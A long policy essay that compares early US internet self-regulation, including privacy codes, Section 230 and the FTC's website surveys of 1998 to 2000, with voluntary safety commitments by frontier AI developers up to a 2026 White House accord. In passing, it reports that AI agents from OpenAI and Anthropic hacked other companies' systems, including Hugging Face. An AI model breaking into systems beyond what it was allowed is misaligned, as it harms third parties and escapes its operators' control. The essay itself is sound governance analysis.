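# Early Internet Self-Regulation and What It Predicts for Frontier AI Commitments

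## Internet self-regulation and the promises of AI developers

In the second half of the 1990s, as the internet turned from a research network into a marketplace, the United States government left much of its governance to the companies building it. Congress shielded online services from many lawsuits, the White House told federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself, and trade groups wrote codes of conduct on privacy and advertising. Three decades later, frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) are governed in a broadly similar way. Since 2023 they have made public promises about testing, security and oversight, mostly at a government's invitation. When President Donald Trump announced the best known of the recent promises in September 2026, he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Associated Press'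 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Whether internet self-regulation is a useful guide to AI developers' promises depends on what people tried in the 1990s, and they tried several things.

### The arrangements and their names

Self-regulation, in the strict sense, means rules that an industry writes, monitors and enforces for itself. The BBBOnline Privacy Program, which opened in 1998, came close to this definition. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of early privacy programmes published by the non-profit World Privacy Forum, describes its verification, monitoring, consumer complaints procedure and seal for complying companies to display. Several hundred companies took part in the programme's early years.

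A voluntary code is a written set of promises that a company may join, and usually leave, without legal penalty. Online advertising companies adopted one through the Network Advertising Initiative, which dates from 1999, and by 2003 all but two members had left. A code is only the first of three parts of self-regulation, which also requires monitoring and enforcement, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

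Under co-regulation, companies write the detailed rules and the state can enforce them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), for example, lets an industry group write its own guidelines for handling children's data and submit them for approval to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the act, though companies outside the scheme must meet the same statutory standards. Gellman and Dixon note that few companies joined.

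Liability immunity, a legal rule that shields a company from being sued for a class of harms, belongs in the history of internet self-regulation because it removes one of the outside checks on a company without creating rules of conduct. The standard example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. If a user posts a libel on a message board, the victim can sue the user but generally not the company that runs the board. The law is still in dispute. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes Democratic proposals to lift the immunity for matters such as harassment and wrongful death, and Republican proposals aimed at how platforms moderate speech.

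Last, in a multistakeholder body, companies, experts, civil society and sometimes governments set rules together. One example is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. Industry, academics and public interest groups all contributed to its Platform for Privacy Preferences, a format that let websites state their privacy policies in a form browsers could read.

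Real programmes can fit more than one of these categories. Gellman and Dixon, for instance, classify COPPA as government-supported self-regulation, though "co-regulation" is more exact because the state can enforce it.

### The policy choice of 1996 to 2000

The White House set out the American approach most fully in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, released on 1 July 1997 under the names of President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore. The strategy paper did not bind any company, but Clinton issued a directive instructing the heads of departments and agencies to follow its principles in all their work on electronic commerce (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

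There were five principles. The private sector should lead. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where they had to act, they should aim for a legal environment that was predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Governments should recognise that the internet differed from older media. They should also apply consistent principles across borders.

The administration gave industry specific jobs under the first principle. On privacy, it wanted industry to tell people what data companies gathered and give them a choice, evaluate whether firms adopted and followed fair information practices, and resolve disputes. (The FTC later used "fair information practices" for the standards of notice, choice, access and security.) On content, it looked to competing ratings systems, filters and age verification. It also suggested a contract-based system for settling trademark disputes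 over domain names out of court.

Governments were to avoid imposing new and unnecessary regulations, bureaucratic procedures, taxes and tariffs on internet commerce. They were not to assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television suited the internet, or to mandate technical standards.

The administration had several reasons for this. It thought technology moved so fast that rules, especially technology-specific ones, were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and that regulation would reduce the supply of services and raise their price. National rules also fitted the network badly because it was decentralised and little constrained by borders. Other governments were starting to tax and restrict online commerce, and the administration wanted to act first. On privacy, it also argued that the First Amendment protects the free flow of information.

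Most of these are reasons to doubt that governments would write good rules, not evidence that companies would write better ones or keep them. The administration did have such evidence for technical standards, where voluntary bodies had a track record and required proof that a standard worked in practice before adopting it. It had almost none for privacy, because the major privacy codes only began in 1997. The Framework also overlooks that a product may fail to connect with other products if it ignores a technical standard, while a website works just as well if it ignores its privacy promise.

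The White House still wanted government involved in some areas. It was drafting legislation to carry out two new copyright treaties, called government action appropriate to protect against fraud, and kept export controls on encryption. It also conceded that self-regulation alone might not be enough for electronic payments. People whose data websites collected, however, could expect an industry code rather than a statute.

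Alongside that code, the administration warned that if industry did not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy", and said that government action might be required on children's data. This is a regulatory threat, meaning the chance, as companies see it, that a binding law will follow if they do not act. The Framework did not define "effective", so companies had to guess how much protection would be enough to avoid a law.

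The codes followed quickly. Companies that sold information for identifying or locating people formed the Individual Reference Services Group in 1997. The Online Privacy Alliance and BBBOnline began in 1998, the advertisers' initiative in 1999, and the Privacy Leadership Initiative in 2000. Also in 2000, the Department of Commerce opened the US-EU Safe Harbor, which let American companies self-certify that they met set standards for handling European data. Congress carried out the threat of legislation on children's data by passing COPPA in 1998. But it passed no general online privacy law, even after the FTC reported in 2000 that self-regulation had fallen "well short" of the protection the agency was seeking. The reference services group closed in 2001, the Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years, and BBBOnline stopped taking applications in 2007.

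### What AI developers have promised

The AI promises are fewer and come from a much smaller set of companies. In order:

- The 2023 White House commitments were eight promises on safety, security and trust, from testing models for dangerous abilities before release to guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and marking AI-generated content. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September, with Apple joining in 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*.
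- In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds.
- A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each issued one before Seoul, and each company can rewrite its own.
- In the September 2026 accord, signed at the White House on the 29th, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

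Two other agreements from 2026 are similar. In May, companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess their models, but officials gained no power to block a release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. On 9 November, nine companies and the leaders of nine countries signed a declaration in Paris. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes a commitment to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. As written, that commitment leans towards co-regulation. The United States did not sign, and only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, did.

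The accord is still taking shape. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the six companies have agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Some of the official reasoning for the 2026 AI accord resembled arguments from 1997. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and Trump said that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes both and adds that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. In 1997, however, the worry was that nervous customers would stay away from online shops, which gave companies a commercial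 reason to look trustworthy. The 2026 accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Those victims were third parties, and a company does not directly lose sales when third parties are hurt.

### What counts as an accountability failure

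"Self-regulation failed" is too vague for this comparison, which needs a narrower term. An accountability failure is a case in which a company broke a promise, or a foreseeable harm occurred, and nobody could impose a consequence on the company. To identify one, a researcher needs the dated text of the promise (or a dated warning of the harm) and a record of what happened. The researcher also needs to know who had the power to respond, such as a regulator with a statute, a court with a plaintiff, a certifier who can withdraw a seal, or a trade body that can expel a member. Bad publicity counts as a consequence only if the company lost something identifiable because of it, such as a contract.

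This test differs from the one Gellman and Dixon apply. They count a scheme as a failure if its self-regulatory organisation disappears, which is reasonable if the question is whether such schemes last. But a programme can close without any member having broken its word, or survive while members break theirs. The Safe Harbor was still running in 2011, when Gellman and Dixon cited three studies showing that many of the companies that claimed to be in it, perhaps most, did not meet its requirements. Even that is not a clean case, because the FTC could act against false claims of membership but hardly ever did. To the person harmed, a power left unused for years may feel much the same as no power at all, but the remedy is to enforce the existing law rather than pass a new one.

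It is harder to classify cases in which a company has published nothing about a commitment. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments using only what the companies had published, and they note that a firm may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A low score therefore reflects missing evidence and doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Some commitments are also so vague that it is hard to name an act that would plainly break them, such as the promise to empower "trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies. If a code is vague enough, observers will find hardly any violations, so the lack of them doesn't show that the companies kept their promises.

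One current case may meet the definition. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that those concerns went unheeded. If the report is right, someone foresaw the harm. But a class action against OpenAI is now before a California court, so it is too early to say that nobody can impose a consequence. If the court finds that the law does not cover what an autonomous model did, and no other authority can step in, the case will meet the definition.

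### What "predicts" can mean

It is worth testing whether a mechanism that shaped the early internet promises is also present now, and whether it tends to produce the same result unless something interrupts it. Even if both are true, the internet record cannot predict with certainty what will become of AI developers' promises.

Gellman and Dixon describe one such mechanism. When regulators or legislators take an interest in an industry, companies fear a law and quickly set up a code. When the officials turn their attention elsewhere, members stop paying for the code or leave it. The Network Advertising Initiative declined in this way, then partly recovered around 2008, when the FTC again took an interest in online privacy. The recovery is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the decline, because the slump in internet advertising after 2000 might explain the decline by itself but does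 not explain why members came back when the FTC's interest returned.

In this form, the prediction can be proved wrong. If the mechanism holds for AI, we should expect companies to weaken their promises as political attention fades, probably starting with the costly parts that outsiders cannot see. If the promises last through a period of little political attention, either the mechanism is weaker than it looked or something has interrupted it, perhaps lawsuits or binding rules abroad such as the European Union's AI Act.

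Nobody can calculate odds for six AI companies and their auditors from the record of early internet self-regulation. Gellman and Dixon found that most of the programmes they reviewed had failed in some substantive way, but they reviewed only eight, all of them about privacy, and left out TRUSTe, a seal programme that was still in business. CSIS, looking at technology regulation more widely, counts as many failures as successes.

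Two of the CSIS examples show why a scheme's mechanism matters more than the number of companies that join. Many businesses joined a US government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful, according to a 2020 inspector general's report. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers share reports of safety incidents, and CSIS credits their scheme with significant improvements in commercial aviation safety. Both schemes asked companies for bad news about themselves. In aviation, the reports circulate anonymously and go to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, instead of straight to regulators or competitors, so a company has less to fear from sending one.

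## Four views of what the internet record predicts

Writers who have taken a position on the AI companies' promises fall roughly into four camps. Critics say self-policing failed online and will fail again, while defenders of light rules say such rules served the internet well and suit AI. A third group treats voluntary promises as a trial stage that makes good law possible. A fourth looks to aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies helped make dangerous work safer. Only the critics and the defenders argue from the internet record, but it can also be used to test the other two positions.

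### Self-policing failed online and will fail again

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, has made this case for years. Axios' *Ex-FCC chief* (2018) reported that he told the big technology companies that responsible conduct now had to go beyond the voluntary commitments of the first digital decades. His main example of failed self-regulation was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

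Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, extended the argument to AI in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They write that the loss of privacy, the spread of misinformation and the concentration of market power resulted from companies' decisions to keep the savings for themselves and leave society with the consequences, not from accidents of technology. They add that many of the same firms could now dominate AI with similar strategies. Wheeler applies this reasoning to the September accord in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

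Linda Griffin, Mozilla's vice president of public policy, reached the same conclusion about the 2023 White House commitments within weeks of the first signatures. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) called them a handshake agreement that the companies would very likely break, because only the companies would enforce it. She also objected that academics and civil society had little part in drafting them. She said her forecast came from decades of watching companies ignore their own rules, but she named no cases, so her argument is only as strong as the record of the codes. She credited the lawmakers of the 1990s with foresight and thought the trouble began later, when Washington too often deferred to the companies.

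In 2017 Luca Belli co-founded the Twitter team that worked on the ethics and accountability of its machine learning, when social media companies were starting to let outside researchers see internal data. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how companies later restricted that access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data feed and began charging as much as tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to the data they need to study systemic risks.

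Belli does not say that any of these companies promised to keep access open, so these are not clear cases of broken promises. They do show that a voluntary arrangement is worth little to the people who depend on it if the company can end it at will.

Belli sees AI developers in a similar position today. They run their own safety tests, choose the methods and decide what counts as harmful behaviour. Even the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, depend mainly on what companies assess and disclose themselves. A chatbot is also harder for outsiders to check than a social media feed, because only the user and the company see the conversation. Belli prefers the model of EU food law, which defines "safe" and requires businesses to document their safety procedures, while national authorities check samples.

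The critics' combined argument is that internet companies ignored or withdrew their voluntary commitments because they benefited from doing so and no outsider could penalise them. AI developers have the same temptations and face the same lack of penalties, so on this view their promises will fail too unless somebody can enforce them.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about why the undertakings failed. In *Demanding an Open Internet*, Wheeler says that the absence of government oversight left the internet to "a handful of corporate autocrats". If he is right, an accord without penalties is in trouble from the start. If the codes decayed for another reason, such as the slump in internet advertising after 2000, the lack of penalties may matter less. The point about the "same firms" matters less than it seems to. Of the accord's six signers, only Google and Meta are among the companies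 Wheeler and Baer name as having fought regulation in the early digital era, but newer companies can have the same incentives.

The critics are open to industry standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) welcomes the idea, provided that government and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The G7 set up the task force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and those standards have force because financial markets shun countries on its blacklist.

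Wheeler also concedes part of the White House's 1997 case, that technology moves too fast for officials to write technical specifications into law. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he instead proposes rules on how the technology's owners behave.

### Light rules served the internet well and suit AI

Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects the critics' view that the United States made "mistakes" with the internet that it must avoid with AI. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that light regulation left room for uses that nobody in government could have predicted, and that stricter rules in the name of safety would have been disastrous.

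He overstates how little officials foresaw. He writes that no lawmaker or regulator 30 years ago thought the internet would produce robust online markets, but the White House's 1997 strategy was entirely about electronic commerce. A narrower version of his point is still right, because officials who expected people to shop online could not have listed the kinds of business that would follow, and a rule can block a business that its drafters never imagined.

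Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the 1997 strategy. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (Rinehart, 2024) describes its method as "minimally viable regulation", in which a government starts with the smallest intervention that will achieve a specific goal, then adjusts it as results come in. Courts settled most early internet disputes, and agencies kept to jobs such as policing fraud. Rinehart believes American platforms and online shops flourished because the government did so little else. He says there is "a lot of good evidence" for this but doesn't present it. He contrasts the 1997 strategy with President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which ran to more than 100 pages and gave federal agencies nearly 100 tasks.

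Singleton offers a different defence in *Self-Regulation*, an older Cato paper written after the FTC surveyed websites in June 1998. Singleton argues that the privacy codes were never real self-regulation, which grows out of demand. Kosher labels are an example, because several certifiers compete and shoppers choose the standard they want. When regulators set the goals and press an industry to meet them, Singleton says, the result has many of the costs of regulation without its safeguards, such as formal rule-making procedures and an estimate of costs and benefits.

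Singleton also disputed how people read the survey, which found privacy policies on 14% of a broad sample of websites. Singleton thought the rate of increase mattered more than the level. Consumers who told pollsters they worried about privacy were flocking to Amazon anyway, and Singleton took this as better evidence of what they wanted than their poll answers.

The paper does not discuss AI, but it matters to the comparison because a reader who accepts its distinction can agree that the privacy codes failed and still deny that self-regulation did. It is hard to say what would count against this distinction. Singleton adds that even a low or negative growth rate would not justify regulation, so hardly any result from the survey could count against the market.

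On AI, the defenders mainly oppose compulsory approval of models before release. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that it would probably add little security while significantly harming innovation and competition. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves questions open.

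Londoño does not support every scheme called voluntary. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), he objected to the White House's decision to keep its framework for testing frontier models secret. He argued that the point of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. An evaluation cannot do that if outsiders do not know who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or what they found.

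A month earlier, Londoño (2026) had gone further in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. The administration had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut them down for weeks. Londoño concluded that the supposedly voluntary tests were a disguised licensing system, because a company that refused them could expect retaliation. His objection is close to Singleton's complaint about the privacy codes, but with much more money at stake. Although he is the leading defender of light rules for AI, he wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and limits the regulators.

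The defenders reason that nobody could have foreseen the best uses of the internet, that early rules would have blocked some of them, and that the United States kept its rules few and prospered. They conclude that the same restraint should work for AI, which is at least as hard to foresee. This argument assumes that the restraint caused the prosperity. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) challenges that assumption. The government paid for the development of the early internet. An antitrust settlement in 1956 opened AT&T's patents to others, IBM separated its software from its hardware in 1969, and the telephone network had to give everyone access on equal terms. On this account, companies could innovate online because earlier policy had stopped the owners of the infrastructure from shutting them out.

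That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the internet grew up without rules, but a weaker one to Rinehart, who counts protecting competition among the government's proper jobs. Neither side can test how much a general privacy law would have slowed growth in the 1990s. Even if light rules did produce the growth, that would not show that companies were accountable. Online commerce could boom while companies broke their privacy codes, so Griffin could be right about the promises even if Rinehart is right about the economy.

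### Voluntary promises are a trial stage before law

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, as Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others were publishing safety frameworks. He defends voluntary commitments as an early stage in making law, and argues that critics are wrong to treat them as a substitute for it.

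Wildeford starts from the premise that governments struggle to regulate harms that nobody yet understands well. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. It is a US law meant to protect the environment, but some of its reviews take more than four or five years and delay clean energy projects. In his view, legislators can learn from a voluntary trial which practices work before making them compulsory. Individual companies write internal policies, governments gather companies around shared goals, and the practices that work become the industry norm. If too few companies follow the norm, or it proves inadequate, legislators can make it binding and add to it. Wildeford says aviation developed this way, with airlines adopting safety practices through their associations before the Federal Aviation Administration turned them into formal rules.

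He also thinks companies remain subject to existing law in the meantime. When a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, regulators relied on a 1991 law about robocalls. The consultant faced a $6 million fine, and the company that transmitted the calls faced a $1 million fine. Negligence law may also give the promises some force. Courts often look at what others in an industry do to decide whether a company took reasonable care, so a practice that begins as a promise can become the standard courts apply to the whole industry.

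Wildeford then gives several reasons why the process might fail. Companies can drop a promise at any time. Google, for example, said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and later removed the commitment. Competition makes this worse, because a company that cuts corners gains on more careful rivals, which pushes all of them to cut corners even if they would prefer to be careful. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and AI developers may not have that long. He concludes that stronger measures "will soon be necessary".

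The position depends on its last step, in which a legislature acts on the lessons of the trial. Wildeford does not discuss the internet, but its record shows that a failed trial does not produce a law by itself. Congress legislated on children's data but not on everyone else's, even after the FTC had found the codes inadequate.

The signs for AI are mixed. Beckedahl (2026), in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*, drily calls the September accord's last sentence its loveliest, the one which allows that it may make sense over time to turn the accord into law. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have already regulated frontier AI by statute, and the top three developers have each proposed plans for a federal law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. California's SB 53 looks like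 an example of Wildeford's process, since it covers the safety frameworks that companies first published voluntarily. But Belli's criticism also applies to it. The law makes the practice compulsory without adding much of a check, since the company still writes the framework and no third party has to confirm it.

Meanwhile, companies keep making new voluntary commitments. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten more commitments on responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The Federation of American Scientists published an article on whether such policies are the foundation for later statutes or fragile measures that the administration intends to leave as they are. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues more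 firmly that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. If Congress has still passed nothing when the next set of pledges appears, it will be hard to keep describing voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to legislation.

### Hazardous industries are the better guide

Websites that collected email addresses may be the wrong comparison for technology that could help someone attack a power grid. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) look at aviation and nuclear power, two industries where human safety is paramount and where, they argue, groups of companies working together were key to improving it. They use incident statistics, regulatory documents, expert assessments and case histories to draw four lessons from each industry. They turn these into two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry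 bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers founded.

They claim that voluntary safety initiatives can do an important job in governing frontier AI because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. They do not mention the internet, so they should not be read as disagreeing with Wheeler or Londoño. Their claim supports "a better guide than the internet" only if the stakes of a promise affect whether companies keep it. Singleton gives a reason to think they do. Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that tests electrical appliances, can sustain a dominant standard because its work concerns matters of life and death and every insurer is eager to avoid liability. Singleton thought privacy lacked that pressure and expected competing standards instead. If the difference is real, a safety promise could last where a privacy promise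 did not, provided that an insurer or someone in a similar position stands to lose money when it fails.

So the analogy holds only if AI developers work under conditions like those of airlines and reactor operators, and they may not. In both older industries, a government agency could stop a company from operating, and the voluntary bodies worked alongside that agency. No US agency has a comparable statutory power over AI models, although the export controls on Anthropic's models had a similar effect for a few weeks. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* proposes giving the government a formal role in AI self-regulation, modelled on a bill for water utilities under which industry would write cybersecurity standards and the government would oversee them. It concedes that AI developers will prefer the status quo and that they have far more influence over legislators than a small water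 company does.

Wildeford raises another problem, though not in reply to Simpson and colleagues. An AI accident might be too large to learn from in the way that traditional industries learn from disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed at Austin in 1911 and killed 78 people. An AI accident might also give less warning than a dam that shows signs of strain. The aviation record is therefore better evidence about small, frequent AI failures, which companies can report and study, than about a single catastrophic one.

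### Where the four views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much growth a country should give up to prevent a given harm. Much of it, though, depends on questions of fact:

- Did the privacy codes work? The critics need them to have failed, while Rinehart's argument about growth could survive their failure. The evidence divided officials even then: Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented when the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000.
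- Why did the codes decay? Gellman and Dixon think that companies lost interest when the regulatory threat faded, which would be a bad omen for the September accord. Singleton had predicted in the 1990s that uniform privacy codes might collapse, but for a different reason, that in many markets consumers did not much care about confidentiality. On that explanation, the AI promises will last if customers or insurers insist on them, whatever happens in Washington.
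- Do outside auditors make a difference? Belli and Londoño disagree about regulation but both want outsiders to be able to check a company's safety claims. The accord promises outside auditors, but it is unclear whether an auditor whom the company chooses and pays will report bad news, or whether anyone outside will hear it.
- Does legal immunity matter? Wildeford expects the fear of negligence suits to keep AI companies careful. That can only happen if courts will hear the suits, and Section 230 blocked many such claims against online services.
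- Have AI developers kept their promises so far? Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues for an external safety standard, says that all three of the top developers have retreated from their own safety commitments, or found ways around them, within the past two years. If that is true, the critics' forecast is already coming in, and Wildeford's trial has produced a result that legislators could act on.
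- Does it change the outcome if the law stands behind a promise? Wheeler is sure that it does. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, shows from the history of securities markets that the answer can change over time. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves and kept a federal regulator in reserve. Gaps appeared, Congress expanded the regulator's powers in 1975, and in Frazier's account self-regulation gradually turned into federal administration under another name. A critic could read that as proof that promises need a state behind them. Frazier, who also writes for Cato, reads it as a warning against giving one private body too much power, and would divide the work among specialised evaluators under different federal agencies, with the government making any decision to block a model.

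## Did the privacy codes of the late 1990s work?

By early 2000, nearly nine in ten busy American websites carried some statement about privacy, but only about one in five met the standard the FTC wanted. The codes got companies to publish something but did much less to give people control over their data. The evidence is better than for most voluntary schemes because for three years in a row researchers counted what websites posted, though the counts are harder to compare than they appear.

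The standard consisted of the four fair information practices. Notice means telling people what data a site collects and how the site uses it. Choice means letting them refuse uses beyond the one they supplied the data for. Access means letting them see and correct the data a company holds about them, and security means protecting that data from unauthorised use.

### The three surveys

In March 1998, forty FTC staff members spent two weeks visiting 1,402 commercial websites. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, who wrote the agency's report to Congress that year, drew their main sample of 674 from all US commercial sites likely to interest consumers. Smaller samples covered health, retail, finance, children's sites and the 111 most popular sites. In the main sample, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% posted any disclosure about it, even though a line such as "Click here to be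 on our mailing list" counted as a disclosure. Only one site in the main sample claimed to offer choice, access and security and also addressed whether it passed data to third parties. The most popular sites did better, with 71% posting a disclosure, but the rest posted none even though their owners could have known from press reports that the FTC would check them.

The two 1999 surveys were run with industry funding by Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, not by the FTC. One covered 361 sites drawn from the 7,500 busiest web servers, and the other covered the top 100 sites. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) reported her results to Congress in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* without having seen the underlying data. Industry funding is a reason for caution, but her conclusion is very unlikely to have pleased the funders. She wrote in *Protecting Privacy Online* that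 an effective self-regulatory regime "has yet to emerge".

In February and March 2000 the Federal Trade Commission repeated its own count, this time among .com sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. *Privacy Online* (2000) reports the results and describes a fairly careful procedure in Appendix A. Staff examined 421 randomly chosen sites and dropped 86 that were foreign, pornographic, inaccessible or otherwise unsuitable. They spent up to twenty minutes searching each site, and a second person checked for anything they had missed. Pairs of analysts then scored the privacy statements separately before agreeing on a final answer.

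| Survey | Sites | Any privacy disclosure | All four practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, main sample | 674 | 14% | 1 site (nearest measure) |
| 1998, most popular | 111 | 71% | 5 sites (nearest measure) |
| 1999, random sample | 361 | 66% | 10% |
| 1999, top 100 | 100 | 93% | 22% |
| 2000, random sample | 335 | 88% | 20% |
| 2000, busiest | 91 | 100% | 42% |

Two of the increases in the table are misleading. The rise from 14% to 66% overstates the industry's progress, because the 1998 sample came from a list of more than 225,000 sites and the 1999 sample from the busiest few thousand. The rise from 71% to 100% among popular sites is a more reliable measure. The rise from 10% to 20% understates progress, because Culnan credited a site with a practice if it mentioned any one element of it, while the FTC in 2000 required several elements of notice and two kinds of choice. Under roughly Culnan's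 scoring, the 2000 results would have been 25% and 57%.

### Why notices spread and the practices did not

A company could make a disclosure in one sentence, and disclosure was also what politicians were most visibly asking for. After the 1998 report, Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told the industry to write voluntary guidelines or risk having Congress do it, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. Sites also had a commercial reason to act, because by mid-1999 the large advertisers IBM, Microsoft and Disney had said they would not advertise on sites that ignored fair information practices. Nobody has separated the effect of this pressure from that of the general growth of online retail, but the timing is consistent with the pressure having had an effect.

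The gap between the two columns exists partly because a site had to pass four tests to count in the second. *Appendix C* shows that in the 2000 random sample 55% passed on notice, 50% on choice, 43% on access and 55% on security. If sites had adopted the practices independently of one another, only 6 or 7% would have passed all four. The actual figure was 20%, so sites tended to adopt the practices together. Sixty-five sites adopted all four, and the other 259 that collected identifying data averaged about one and a half each.

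The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is that access and security are hard to provide. A company must verify people's identities before showing them their records, and a committee of 40 experts convened by the FTC could not agree on how much access was reasonable. Survey results from 1999 and 2000 are consistent with this explanation. ClickZ's *Most Sites Have Privacy Statements* reports that, among sites that collected data and posted a disclosure in 1999, 87% covered some element of notice and 77% some element of choice, but only 46% mentioned security and 40% access. In the 2000 random sample, the share of sites that passes doubles to 41% if access and security are left out.

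Among the busiest sites, though, choice was the harder test. In 2000, 83% of them offered some form of access, but only 67% offered choice over both marketing messages and the sharing of data with third parties. Giving credit for either kind of choice would have raised the share of these sites credited with all four practices from 42% to 63%, a slightly larger gain than from ignoring access and security altogether. An opt-out box is not difficult to build, but it deprives a company of data it could otherwise sell or use for advertising, so the obstacle for the largest sites seems to have been revenue more than engineering. The 83% figure for access is generous, because a site could pass by letting people update an email address. When FTC staff required both review and correction, the figure fell to 47%.

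Companies also had a legal reason to keep their statements short. The FTC could act against a company that broke a stated privacy promise, as it had against the web host GeoCities, but it generally could not require a company to make one. Publishing a detailed policy therefore exposed a company to much more legal risk than publishing a vague one.

Like the 88% figure, the share of AI developers with a published safety framework can reach 100% while the parts that would require developers to spend money or time still have little substance.

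### From backing self-regulation to asking for a law

The FTC first asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online. Of the 212 children's sites in the 1998 survey, 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, according to the FTC, and President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months later. For adults, the FTC advised Congress in July 1998 to wait, but outlined a law in case the industry failed to regulate itself.

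The FTC's 1999 report still concluded that legislation was "not appropriate at this time" and called self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of ensuring fair practices. The commissioners approved the report 3–1. Sheila Anthony, the dissenting commissioner, thought progress had been far too slow and that notice was not enough if the practices behind it were "toothless". Orson Swindle voted with the majority but complained that the report gave industry too little credit. He also warned companies that many people were "eager and willing to regulate" if they failed.

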